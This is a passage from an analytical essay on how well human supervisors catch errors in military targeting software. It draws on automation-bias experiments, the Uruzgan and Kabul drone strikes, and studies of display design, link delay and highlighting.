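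Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that people will uncritically approve an AI's targets. His team found no automation bias in this setting.

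This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. But it doesn't show how well they would catch a wrong recommendation. The reported outcome is how readily people approved strikes, and an approval is an error only if the target was wrong. For example, supervisors might approve 90% of the wrong targets recommended by human analysts and 80% of those recommended by software (invented numbers). They would trust the software less but still approve most of its wrong targets.

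The difference between human and machine advice was much smaller in the aircraft experiment. Both the cadets and the young civilians changed their answers slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, but neither difference was statistically significant. The nature of the tasks may explain the contrast with the Israeli result. Participants in the aircraft experiment only had to identify an object, while the Israeli participants had to decide whether to approve an attack that might also kill bystanders. Some of the Israeli participants may have objected to involving software in that decision even if they thought its information was accurate.

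### What explanations changed

The Israeli researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the reasons for a recommendation. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, these features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between intelligence from humans and intelligence from AI. A commenter on Schneier's post says the explanations were three items of source data for each strike, shown only in the second experiment. If that is right, other differences between the two experiments could explain part of the change.

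Closing the gap would be an improvement if people had been rejecting good recommendations merely because a machine had produced them, but it could also let more mistakes through. Suppose a supervisor rejects 40% of the software's sound recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, and explanations reduce both rates to 30%. The supervisor is now less averse to the software but also catches fewer of its mistakes. An explanation is useful for catching faults only if it increases the difference between the rejection rates for wrong and sound recommendations.

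An explanation that shows its source data can give the supervisor something to question, such as an old photograph or an address they know is out of date. An explanation that only restates the software's reasoning would seem just as convincing if the underlying data were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

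### Why people deferred in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | Participants | What they had apart from the advice | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | Their memory of a symbol | Changed 58% to 67% of the identifications that the robot contradicted |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | A partly hidden aircraft and a guide | Followed wrong AI advice in about 8% (cadets) and 18% (civilians) of trials |
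| Dobos and colleagues | Trainee officers | Video of the person and the object | No significant effect of right or wrong labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Strike scenarios, with explanations in some cases | Approved strikes less readily on AI intelligence, until explanations closed the gap |

The ambiguity of the image probably explains most of the difference between the drone and aircraft results, since people could look again at a wing or a rifle but not at a symbol that had vanished. The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because the aircraft figures appear to include trials where the participant already agreed with the wrong advice. But even if only half of the civilians' first answers were right, they would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 36% of the time, which is well below the rates in the drone studies.

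Feedback may have helped too. In the aircraft task, immediate feedback during practice let participants learn how good they were before they received any advice. In the drone task, the only practice round ended with the robot agreeing with the participant, and the online participants later rated the robot as more capable than themselves. A wartime supervisor who seldom learns which targets were wrong is more like the drone participants in this respect.

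Judging before seeing the advice does not explain the difference, because participants did so in both tasks. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before the advice appears might reduce overtrust, but their participants had already chosen an answer by then, with no time limit. Deliberation can't supply information that people lack. It may well help when they have something to examine, but none of these experiments compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice immediately.

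High stakes do not make people distrust all machine advice. Most participants in the drone studies deferred to the robot, even though the studies emphasized dead children. The odds of reversing a firing decision were more than twice as high when participants had first identified the target as hostile as when they had first identified it as civilian. Like the Israeli finding about collateral damage, this suggests that people are less willing to accept advice to kill than advice to hold fire. That reluctance offers some protection against wrongful attacks but is a drawback in missile defense.

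Military training might explain part of the pattern, since civilians deferred most strongly. But no experiment gave soldiers the drone task, so it is unknown whether they would have resisted the robot's recommendations when they too had only a fading memory to rely on.

All three experiments that tested right and wrong advice also used far more wrong advice than a fielded system should produce. In the aircraft experiment, about half the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved several hundred sound recommendations in a row may therefore do worse than the cadets' 8%, and worse still if they become complacent while handling other tasks.

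### Faults that nobody asks about

The drone, aircraft and gunner experiments tested only commission errors. The experimenter presented a case, asked for a decision and waited for it. In the drone and aircraft tasks, participants had also just given their own answer, so they could see immediately when the advice contradicted it. The researchers measured how people resolve a conflict once they know about it.

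A supervisor of a real decision-support system may never see the conflict, because the recommendation often arrives before the supervisor has formed any opinion about the target, and an entry from an outdated list looks like any other. Someone could do very well at the aircraft task and still not think to check such an entry against another source.

These designs are even less able to measure omission errors, because no recommendation appears for anyone to assess. Kahn and colleagues say they could not test for them. Their experiment included rounds without advice, but in those rounds participants gave one answer and moved on. A test would have to leave people in charge of a system that seems to be working, introduce a fault without telling them, and record whether and how quickly they notice.

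## Does distance make faults harder to notice?

To check a recommendation, a supervisor needs something to compare it with. Someone near the target can look, listen and ask a neighbor, while a supervisor on another continent has a screen, a chat window and a radio. Being remote brings several disadvantages, not all of which worsen with distance. The supervisor observes the target only by sight, through a narrow camera view. Signals arrive late and the video is degraded. People who know the place are hard to reach, and those who may be killed can seem less real.

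Two US strikes help to show the effects of remoteness without targeting software, because people chose the targets. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada tracked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, killing up to 23 civilians. In August 2021, a Reaper drone destroyed an aid worker's car in Kabul, killing ten people. In both cases people misidentified the targets, but a supervisor checking a wrong software label from afar would have to rely on the same kinds of evidence.

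### What the camera leaves out

The Predator over Uruzgan flew nearly three miles up, and its crew sat 7,000 miles away, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Until sunrise the crew relied on infrared video, which records heat and cannot show the color of clothing. They heard nothing from the ground. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from Major General Timothy McHale's official investigation. He compares the crew's comments to subtitles added to a silent movie. The crew took a cold patch on the passengers' chests as a sign of weapons hidden under clothing, and a warm patch in the back of a truck as "all their guns".

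A drone operator also has to choose between detail and breadth. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera's picture is 1,000 pixels wide. If it covers 200 meters of ground, each pixel covers 20 centimeters, and a child 30 centimeters across the shoulders fills one or two pixels. If the operator zooms in until the picture covers 20 meters, the child is 15 pixels wide, but nearby vehicles may be out of view. During the Uruzgan operation, a commander in Florida doubled the number of analysts watching the video, but this did not widen the camera's view.

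About an hour before the strike, the analysts counted 21 men, two possible children and no women. The vehicles carried more than 30 people, including women, one of whom later said that men and women had got out to pray that morning. A military lawyer in Kandahar who watched the same video called its resolution "fairly poor" and reasonably concluded that if the analysts could recognize a child in it, the child must have been quite young. Poor video makes it less certain that something the analysts didn't see was absent, though it can make a clear sighting more significant.

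### How far a car moves during the delay

Link delay is the time it takes to process signals and send them between a remote system and its supervisor. A car moving at 15 meters a second (54 kilometers an hour) travels 30 meters during a two-second delay. The supervisor sees the car where it was two seconds earlier, and an order to the drone takes more time to arrive.

Delays can be longer than that. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, the commander of a Predator squadron says a "six-second satellite delay" prevented pilots in the United States from flying entire missions, so crews near the runway handled takeoff and landing. Six seconds is the commander's round figure rather than a measurement, but in that time the car would have moved 90 meters.

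The speed of light accounts for little of this delay. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometers up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes a quarter of a second, so sending video one way and a command the other takes about half a second. Encoding, relaying and displaying the video would have to account for most of a six-second delay. Satellites in low orbit shorten the trip, and after a test on an MQ-9A in December 2022, the manufacturer reported that they significantly reduced the delay, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023).

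Delay can hide a software fault because the supervisor may attribute the error to the delay. Suppose a targeting system draws a marker on a moving car, and the marker reaches the screen two seconds later than the video. If drivers are keeping a two-second gap, the marker will appear almost exactly on the car behind. A supervisor who knows about the delay will learn to ignore the mismatch, and may then ignore it when the software has selected the wrong car.

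Satellite links also limit video quality. In a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, Baghal argues that the links' capacity has not kept pace with the data that drone sensors produce. When a link can't carry everything, engineers have to reduce the detail, the frame rate or the number of video feeds, and any of these could remove the evidence that a label is wrong.

Delay probably mattered little in the two strikes. The vehicles in Uruzgan rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour on the rough tracks, and analysts had hours to study them. The car in Kabul was parked. Delay also makes no difference to someone checking whether a building belongs on a target list. It matters most when the target is moving or somebody walks into view at the last moment.

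### Uruzgan: the people who noticed could not reach the commander

A US Special Forces team was waiting for daylight to search the village of Khod when the Predator crew began following the vehicles. The team's commander could not see the vehicles himself. He relied on what the crew in Nevada told him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack, and the commander came to believe that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements.

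Image analysts called screeners watched the drone's video at Hurlburt Field in Florida and typed their observations to the crew. The table uses messages and interviews quoted in Geographical Imaginations, and its information about the helicopters comes from the Los Angeles Times.

| Local time | Contrary sign | Who noticed it | Why it did not prevent the strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5:36–5:38 a.m. | One child, then two, beside a vehicle | Screeners in Florida | The drone crew doubted it and reported "two possible children" |
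| 7:10 a.m. | The vehicles were heading west, away from the US team | Screeners in Florida | The drone crew thought the vehicles might be circling round and did not pass on the assessment |
| After 8 a.m. | No hostile act, no heavy weapons, growing distance | A military lawyer in Kandahar | Headquarters agreed to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know |
| During the attack | Brightly colored clothing | A helicopter crew | The helicopters had already fired |

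The drone crew added the word "possible". The screeners had reported children without qualification, at least in the messages read to investigators. When the ground team asked about ages, the crew estimated about 12 without first consulting the screeners. The soldier who relayed information between the aircraft and the commander replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By then, a child first reported as helping to load a car was being reported as a possible fighter.

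The screeners had no direct line to the ground team. They could write only to the drone crew and the headquarters in Kandahar, so the crew decided which of their doubts to pass on to the team. Headquarters also had difficulty reaching the commander, whose team probably kept its satellite radio off to save the batteries. Staff would have had to message the drone crew, who would have radioed the team to switch on a satellite phone. The commander was preparing to destroy the vehicles while officers in Kandahar were arranging to stop them. He insisted that he had reported his intention, but investigators could not find a record of it.

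People also disagreed about where the vehicles were heading and how soon they could reach the team. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometers from the team when the aircraft first spotted them and 15 kilometers away when the helicopters struck, but a colonel at Bagram Air Field pressed for a strike because he thought they were getting closer. An icon on the video showed their direction, and he admitted to investigators that he had missed it, which was a problem of screen design as well as distance. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one helicopter pilot estimated three hours. Headquarters had measured the gap at 12.8 kilometers. Even on a straight road, the vehicles would have had to average 38 kilometers an hour to cover that in 20 minutes, more than twice their usual top speed that morning.

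Local knowledge didn't always help. The drone crew took the passengers' dawn prayer as a sign that they were Taliban, although devout Muslims normally pray at dawn. But the Afghan soldiers in Khod, who knew the area, also thought the vehicles were hostile, because in their experience people only drove there at night with lights on when they were coming to fight. The ground commander saw the departure of women and children from nearby villages as another warning. Being close to the area gave these men more information about their surroundings but not about the vehicles, and nobody could ask the passengers who they were.

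U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarizes the official findings that drone personnel ignored or downplayed evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts failed to give the commander proper analysis. So failing to notice the evidence was only part of the problem in Uruzgan. People in Florida and Kandahar recognized important signs from far away, but the person who could stop the attack never heard their full objections.

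### Kabul: eight hours on the car, two minutes on the courtyard

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and more than 100 civilians, US forces expected another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. They had up to six Reaper drones watching a compound they associated with the Islamic State. When a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m., they followed it for the rest of the day. General Kenneth McKenzie gave this timeline in a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing.

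The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for a US-based aid group. He was collecting his employer's laptop, driving colleagues and taking water home to his family. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses documents from the first military inquiry to show how analysts interpreted these errands. They took a package for explosives because of its size and how carefully someone loaded it. They thought his "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid cameras. When he reached home, a man closed the gate behind the car, and an official took this as another sign of the plot.

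The team running the strike was in Qatar. According to Roque, in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the man who approved it was Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander at Kabul airport. McKenzie put Ahmadi's house about three kilometers from the airport. Donahue was therefore closer to his target than the commander in Uruzgan was to the vehicles, but with no one at the house he was still supervising remotely and depended just as much on the video.

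The Corolla entered the courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53, killing seven children. In eight hours of observation, the team had learned a lot about the car's movements but almost nothing about who was waiting at the house. A child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, but according to CBS News, nobody noticed the child in real time. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, as saying that the child was "100 percent not obvious" even to an image analyst.

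Khan reports that the CIA was also following the car with a drone and saw children, possibly inside it, moments before impact. The military did not control that drone, and the inquiry documents do not mention the sighting, though they recommend better coordination. Communication within the military was poor too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Said explains that the teams supporting the drones could give the strike team extra context only through a secure chat.

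Within 20 minutes of the missile hitting, members of the strike team and other officials learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties in the video. Within about three hours, analysts had gone through the footage frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead. They were still as far from Kabul as before, but they now had time to stop the video and were looking for civilians instead of a bomber. At least some of the failure therefore came from haste and expectation rather than from the camera.

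Other evidence could not have appeared on video. Reporters for The New York Times interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives and learned that the supposed safe house was his boss's home. A phone call to the aid group that morning might have revealed this, but the military would have had to know whom to call, and it feared an attack at any moment.

### Is it easier to kill through a screen?

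Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the emotional effect of distance in 2017, using ladybugs because people tend to like them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that they gave each of 317 students ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it remotely, watching and hearing it over a video call. The machine was fake, so no ladybugs died.

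Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer than those using video. Among those using video, the machine's supposed distance made little difference. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the university's own account, gives the two supposed locations as California and Virginia. If the same holds in war, a supervisor watching on a screen from one kilometer away may feel no more reluctance than one in Nevada.

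But killing insects at an experimenter's request is very different from approving an airstrike, and the participants were students rather than soldiers. The experiment also measured willingness to kill and included no faults for participants to notice. A reluctant supervisor might plausibly look again before approving an attack and so catch more errors, but the ladybug experiment did not test this.

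The Uruzgan case is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. One of the Florida analysts complained that the drone crew's "desire to engage targets" was distorting their judgment. The transcripts support this, since a crew member called the vehicles a "sweet" target, with an expletive. Yet the Florida analysts, who were also thousands of miles away and watching the same video, argued for restraint. Emotional distance can't explain why one remote group wanted a strike and another doubted the case for it. Their jobs may explain more, because the crew expected to take part in the attack and the analysts did not.

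Remote crews are not necessarily indifferent either. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites a study of 709 US drone pilots by Otto and Webber, who found that one in twelve had at least one recorded mental-health problem between 2003 and 2011. Their rate of diagnoses did not differ significantly from that of pilots in crewed aircraft. These findings don't show how the pilots felt about any particular target, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that killing by video means nothing to them.

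People can also misjudge strangers for reasons unrelated to screens. Danielson (2024) reports five studies in which people tended to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone were enemies, and this assumption made them less concerned about collateral damage. A soldier at a checkpoint could make the same assumption as a drone crew.

### The case for keeping the supervisor far away

A remote crew has advantages that the Vincennes crew lacked. Nobody is shooting at them, so they don't have to fire first to survive. They can watch for hours, while a fast jet may have only minutes, and they can send the video to lawyers and analysts around the world. "Time is not our enemy. We own time," boasted the commander of the Air Force wing that flew the Predators, as quoted in Geographical Imaginations.

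Uruzgan supports part of this case. The people who raised the best objections before the attack were remote, and they could object only because the drone had sent them its video. Without it, the commander would not have received even the weakened warning about children. The helicopter crews were much closer, but they arrived believing that dozens of Taliban were about to overrun US troops. Being close helped them recognize civilians by their bright clothing, but only after they had fired, which was too late for many of the passengers.

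Physical safety did not make the drone crew patient. The pilot told investigators that the "most conservative" course was to assume that the vehicles might be circling toward the US team. He took caution to mean protecting the soldiers on the ground, while a former brigade commander on the investigating team took it to mean not firing. In the Kabul strike, too, the strike team was in no danger but feared for the people at the airport. Moving supervisors out of danger removes their fear for themselves, which is a real gain, but they still have comrades to worry about.

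Longer observation can also strengthen a mistaken belief. Suppose an ordinary driver is just as likely as a bomber to make a stop or load a box. Seeing such acts, however many, should not change the odds that the driver is a bomber. But if analysts wrongly treat each act as 1.5 times as likely for a bomber, ten acts multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With these invented numbers, a 1% suspicion would rise to 37% without any real evidence. This is confirmation bias, which Said considered an important factor in the Kabul strike. He recommended procedures to counter it, including having someone on the strike team argue the opposite case.

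McKenzie rejected the comparison between Kabul and planned counterterrorism strikes from afar, which would allow time to learn a target's usual routine. The distinction is fair, since analysts who had watched Ahmadi for a week might have recognized the stops as his commute. But McKenzie also said that Kabul "was not a rushed strike", and eight hours of surveillance did not prevent it. Extra time is most useful when analysts spend it testing other explanations, for example by checking who owns the building, rather than collecting more ambiguous video.

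Extra reviewers can catch what a tired crew overlooks, as the screeners did, but they add little if they all depend on the same picture, as with the false track in the F/A-18 shootdown. Their agreement can also create false confidence. The Predator pilot remarked that he would make a radio call and then find the screeners had "said the same thing". He was treating them as confirmation of his own view, when their job was to supply the assessments he passed on.

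Neither strike shows how a nearby crew would have handled the same evidence. Like the Patriot and Vincennes cases, the two strikes also don't show how often supervision succeeds. Laboratory studies of remoteness have often examined other questions. The ladybug experiment is one example, and another is *Making Decisions From a Distance* (Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, 2015), a study of risk-taking and dehumanization in medical decisions made through technology. To measure how distance affects fault detection, researchers would need to give every participant the same targeting software with the same planted errors. They could then vary the link delay, the width of the camera view or access to a person at the scene, one at a time, and compare hit rates and false-alarm rates.

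The two strikes don't establish those rates, but they are evidence against treating distance as a single handicap that grows with every mile. In Uruzgan, a direct line from the Florida screeners to the ground commander would have let him hear that the vehicles were leaving, without anyone changing location.

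## How does screen design change what supervisors notice?

In Uruzgan, a colonel overlooked the icon showing which way the vehicles were heading, and aboard the Vincennes, the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Better screens might have helped both men. Experiments give some idea of how much a display can help, but many used faults that are easier to show on a screen than a wrong target.

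### From a paper checklist to a five-second alert

The clearest before-and-after comparison concerns the technical health of drones rather than the choice of targets. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five reserve soldiers with four to seven years' experience with military drones monitor simulated drones for faults. The researchers changed the display step by step, and the same soldiers returned to test each version, at least a month apart.

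At first, each soldier watched five drones. The screen showed 13 health readings for one drone at a time, and the soldier compared each reading with a paper checklist of acceptable ranges, which varied with the stage of the flight. Checking one drone took about 5 minutes, so checking all five would have taken about 25. The soldiers noticed most faults late and found the work exhausting in less than an hour.

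| Display | Time to notice a health fault | Time to notice a route deviation | Time to find a fault's source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper checklist, one drone on screen at a time | Late (no average given) | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Status markers, all drones on screen at once | 5 seconds | No improvement | No improvement |
| One status icon per drone on the map, plus a route alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | No improvement |
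| Trend graphs added | 5 seconds | Not reported separately | Under 5 minutes in 95% of cases |

The markers showed whether each reading was normal, slightly outside its range or faulty. Porat and colleagues added them at the same time as they put all the drones on screen together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the markers. Probably both changes mattered, because soldiers wouldn't notice a warning on a hidden page. A full check of one drone still took two minutes, but the soldiers no longer needed a round of checks to find a fault.

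Markers did not help the soldiers diagnose faults, because a marker can show that oil pressure is low without showing why. The graphs helped because they showed how a reading had changed over time. For example, pressure that sinks for ten minutes suggests a leak, while a sudden drop to zero may only mean a broken sensor. But the soldiers could supervise only about 10 drones with the graphs, compared with 15 to 17 in the previous version, mainly because they spent longer investigating each fault.

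The sample was very small, at five people, and they used the displays in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed, though I doubt it contributed much.

Practice probably doesn't explain the gains, because it should have improved every measure gradually, whereas each one improved only when the researchers changed the part of the display that affected it. The results are average times, without hit rates or false-alarm rates. This is a bigger gap, because a display that flagged every drone as faulty would also produce very fast detection.

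### Why an alert misses a fault that nobody foresaw

An alert relies on a comparison that someone programmed in advance. The route alert worked because the computer had the planned route and the drone's reported position, and a designer had realized that drones might stray. Similarly, Porat and colleagues say their graphs suit only mature systems with few kinds of fault and a well-established link between each reading and its cause.

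A program can catch some targeting faults by comparing a report's date with an age limit, or a target's coordinates with the no-strike list. But it can't compare the label "launcher" with the object's true identity, because the classifier is used when that identity is unknown. A comparison also fails when the data it relies on are wrong. A clinic missing from an outdated no-strike list will pass the check, and a drone that reports a false position can appear to be on its route.

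Alerts may make unforeseen faults harder to catch. A supervisor who has often seen the alerts work could reasonably start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, which leads to omission errors. Adding more alerts also adds to the supervisor's work, because automation that monitors other automation is one more system for the user to monitor, as Cook and Smallman (2013) warn in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*. They interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded that the displays of the time did not meet supervisors' needs.

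Supervisors have to examine the evidence themselves to find faults that no alert covers. How well they do so depends partly on where the display directs their attention.

### What people miss beside a highlighted target

Targeting software commonly draws a box around an object or points an arrow at it. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested the effect of such highlighting on 16 people, half of them military. They stood in a virtual-reality room and searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed toward every tank and half the mines, but never toward a soldier. A marker confirmed when a target the arrow pointed toward was in view.

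A nuclear device also occasionally appeared near a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else and had made it stand out more than the ordinary targets. Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the device 72% of the time when it was near an unhighlighted soldier but only 53% when it was near a highlighted tank.

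Participants found mines marked by arrows much faster than unmarked ones, with no significant difference in accuracy. But each search ended when the participant reported a target, so participants whom an arrow led quickly to the tank had less time to come across the device. Some of the difference in finding the device may also have come from the tanks themselves, since arrows always marked tanks and never soldiers.

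In a follow-up by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. Highlighting that was right either 100% or 75% of the time again helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller at 75%. More realistic images made people rely more on reliable highlighting, so greater realism does not necessarily lead people to examine an image more closely.

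These experiments measured whether people missed things the software had not highlighted, which is a different error from accepting a wrong label. This matters for targeting because a supervisor studying a vehicle that the software has boxed may overlook a child beside the wall. Making the software less reliable would reduce this effect but would be a poor solution. Letting the supervisor switch the box off, or showing the wider scene without it, seems more sensible, though neither experiment tested this.

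Graybeal, an engineering psychologist who worked for the US Army, had soldiers search scenes for threats with no highlighting, with accurate highlighting, and with highlighting at various small angles from the threat. Accurate highlighting helped substantially, but misplaced highlighting had negative effects. A marker that lags behind a moving car because of link delay could mislead a remote supervisor in a similar way.

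### Changes that happen while the supervisor is busy

Displays also change while people are looking elsewhere. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, tested change detection with a digital map that US Army vehicle commanders and battle staff were using at the time. Eighteen students watched for changes and reported them as quickly as possible. The map was simple, with one icon for the user's own position and at most one other.

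The students noticed every time the other icon appeared or disappeared. They missed about a quarter of the changes in vehicle type, and they noticed only 53% of the changes between armored and wheeled vehicles. The symbols were about a quarter of an inch across, and the armored and wheeled ones looked alike. The students also missed more than a quarter of short movements near the edge of the map, where an approaching enemy might well first appear.

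Interruptions had a much larger effect. From time to time, a window appeared with another task for the student, such as sending a message. If an icon changed just as the last window closed, students noticed the change less than half the time. A change on a screen normally produces a flicker that attracts the eye, but a closing window makes a large area flicker, which hides the flicker from the icon.

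These students had no military training and the changes meant nothing to them, so an experienced user might do better. But they knew that changes were coming and had only one icon to watch. A supervisor who was reading a chat message when a site moved from the target list to the no-strike list would have neither advantage.

Changes are even harder to notice when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people noticed a change on a military map 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when two others happened with it. They noticed all three only 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected if they noticed each change independently (0.693³). So people can notice most individual changes and still miss at least one most of the time when three happen at once. They were also worse at noticing disappearances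 than appearances, which is a problem if the only sign that an attack should not go ahead is a site's removal from a list.

Situation displays typically show only the current state, as Smallman and St. John point out in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. This is part of the reason supervisors miss changes, because nothing on the screen marks a change as new once it has happened. Durlach and Chen recommend a tool that lists what changed during an interruption, although such a list also gives supervisors more to read. In early experiments, people using one such list found changes faster and more reliably, but in a later air-warfare simulation, people who had several other tasks did worse with it than without it.

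### Showing the software's reasoning and doubts

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much a display shows about what the software is doing and why. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a common model with three levels. The first level shows the software's current goals and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and how uncertain they are.

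*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three levels of transparency in a program that helped participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles. The program recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In three of every eight missions, it was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better at higher levels of transparency, without taking longer to respond or having a heavier workload.

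This is encouraging because the improvement came in a task where people had to decide when to reject a recommendation. It also suggests how showing the reasoning can help. If the program shows that it chose a route to save fuel, a supervisor who knows that the commander cares only about speed can see why the route is wrong. But this works only if the supervisor has information that the program lacks. The program was also wrong far more often than a fielded system should be, as was the adviser in the aircraft experiment.

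Other results are less favorable. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets using automatic software. Showing them the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the results helped them classify more targets correctly, but it slowed their decisions and increased their workload. In another experiment, people followed the actions of a robot that carried supplies for a squad. Seeing its predictions helped them understand it, but adding information about its uncertainty did not help further. In experiments with RoboLeader, a program that suggested new routes for a convoy of robots, ambiguous information in the explanations encouraged complacency.

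Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested a display of uncertainty on active-duty soldiers and analyzed data from 29 of them. In virtual reality, each soldier watched a figure in camouflage approach and decided whether it was friendly or an enemy. Sometimes the display showed only a box around the figure. At other times, it also showed the software's changing estimate of the threat above the box, as either a bar or a row of ten dots. Eight filled dots meant roughly an 80% chance that the figure was an enemy.

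The researchers expected the estimates to improve decisions, but they found little evidence that they affected errors overall. The more worrying result concerned distant figures whose camouflage was clearly friendly or clearly hostile. With the plain box, soldiers who answered "enemy" were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 38% for those who answered "friendly". They seem to have answered "enemy" only when they were fairly sure. With the dots, the rates were 33% and 37%, so this caution had largely disappeared. The ranges of uncertainty around 18% and 33% overlap, so a larger experiment might find a smaller difference. But the soldiers seem to have relied on the software's estimates most when the figure was far away, which is also when the estimates were least accurate.

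Confidence displays, like the explanations in the Israeli experiments, may make people more willing to follow the software without helping them catch its mistakes. Puscas adds that dashboards designed to explain a weapon's reasoning make the interface more complex, and that complexity can weaken human control.

### Redesigning one approval screen

Suppose a decision-support system recommends an attack on a warehouse that it has labeled a weapons store. The label comes from an informant's report that is 14 months old. An aid group has since rented the building, and an analyst has recorded the lease in a separate database. The table compares a poor approval screen with a better one. The case and its numbers are invented.

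| Feature | Poor screen | Redesigned screen | Evidence for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source dates | None | "Informant report: 14 months old", with a warning once it passes an age limit | Indirect: markers and alerts helped five drone operators notice faults |
| Conflicting evidence | None | The lease, next to the informant's report | Indirect: people rejected wrong plans better when they could see more of the reasoning |
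| Confidence | "91%" | "91%", with the reasons and the software's past accuracy on similar sites | Mixed |
| Image | A close view with a red box | A second image from another source, showing the street without a box or label | Indirect: highlighting drew attention away from other objects |
| Approving or rejecting | One click to approve, a form to reject | One click and a short reason for either | A recommendation only |

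None of the experiments tested this whole screen, or any of its features in a real targeting cell. The age warning has perhaps the best support because it resembles the alerts in the drone study, but someone still has to choose the age that triggers it. A 14-month-old report may be good evidence of where a bridge is but useless for finding a truck. If the screen gives only the age, the supervisor has to work out what it means, and such ambiguous information could do more harm than good.

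Showing conflicting evidence could make the largest difference in this case, because the lease is the only fact that exposes the mistake. But if the targeting system is not connected to the analyst's database, the space for conflicting evidence will be blank, and a supervisor may assume that none exists. The screen should therefore list which databases the software searched and which it could not reach. It would also be better for a separate program or person to look for evidence against the attack, because software that has missed the lease once may well miss it again.

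The second image has to come from an independent source, because another frame from the same video would share the first image's faults. Even a good independent image may not show what a warehouse holds, because one full of flour can look exactly like one full of rockets.

The case for making approval and rejection take equal effort rests more on common sense than on evidence. If a rejection takes two minutes and an approval takes one second, a tired supervisor with a long list has a reason to approve. Approval should probably take more effort than rejection for a fixed target such as a warehouse, where a wrong rejection does little harm, but this would not suit missile defense. Equal effort is impossible under management by exception, because the supervisor approves by doing nothing.

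Experienced users' screen preferences would not settle these questions, since users may prefer a screen because it makes approval quick and easy. Earlier research had shown that experts' intuitions about displays are unreliable, so Cook and Smallman asked their experts about tasks and future automation instead of display preferences.

The redesigned screen would also take longer to use. If a supervisor spends 90 seconds on each recommendation instead of 20 (again, invented times), they can review 40 an hour instead of 180. If the software keeps producing 180 an hour, the supervisor must either let most of them wait or stop reading the evidence that the redesign added.

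## How many machines or targets can one person supervise?

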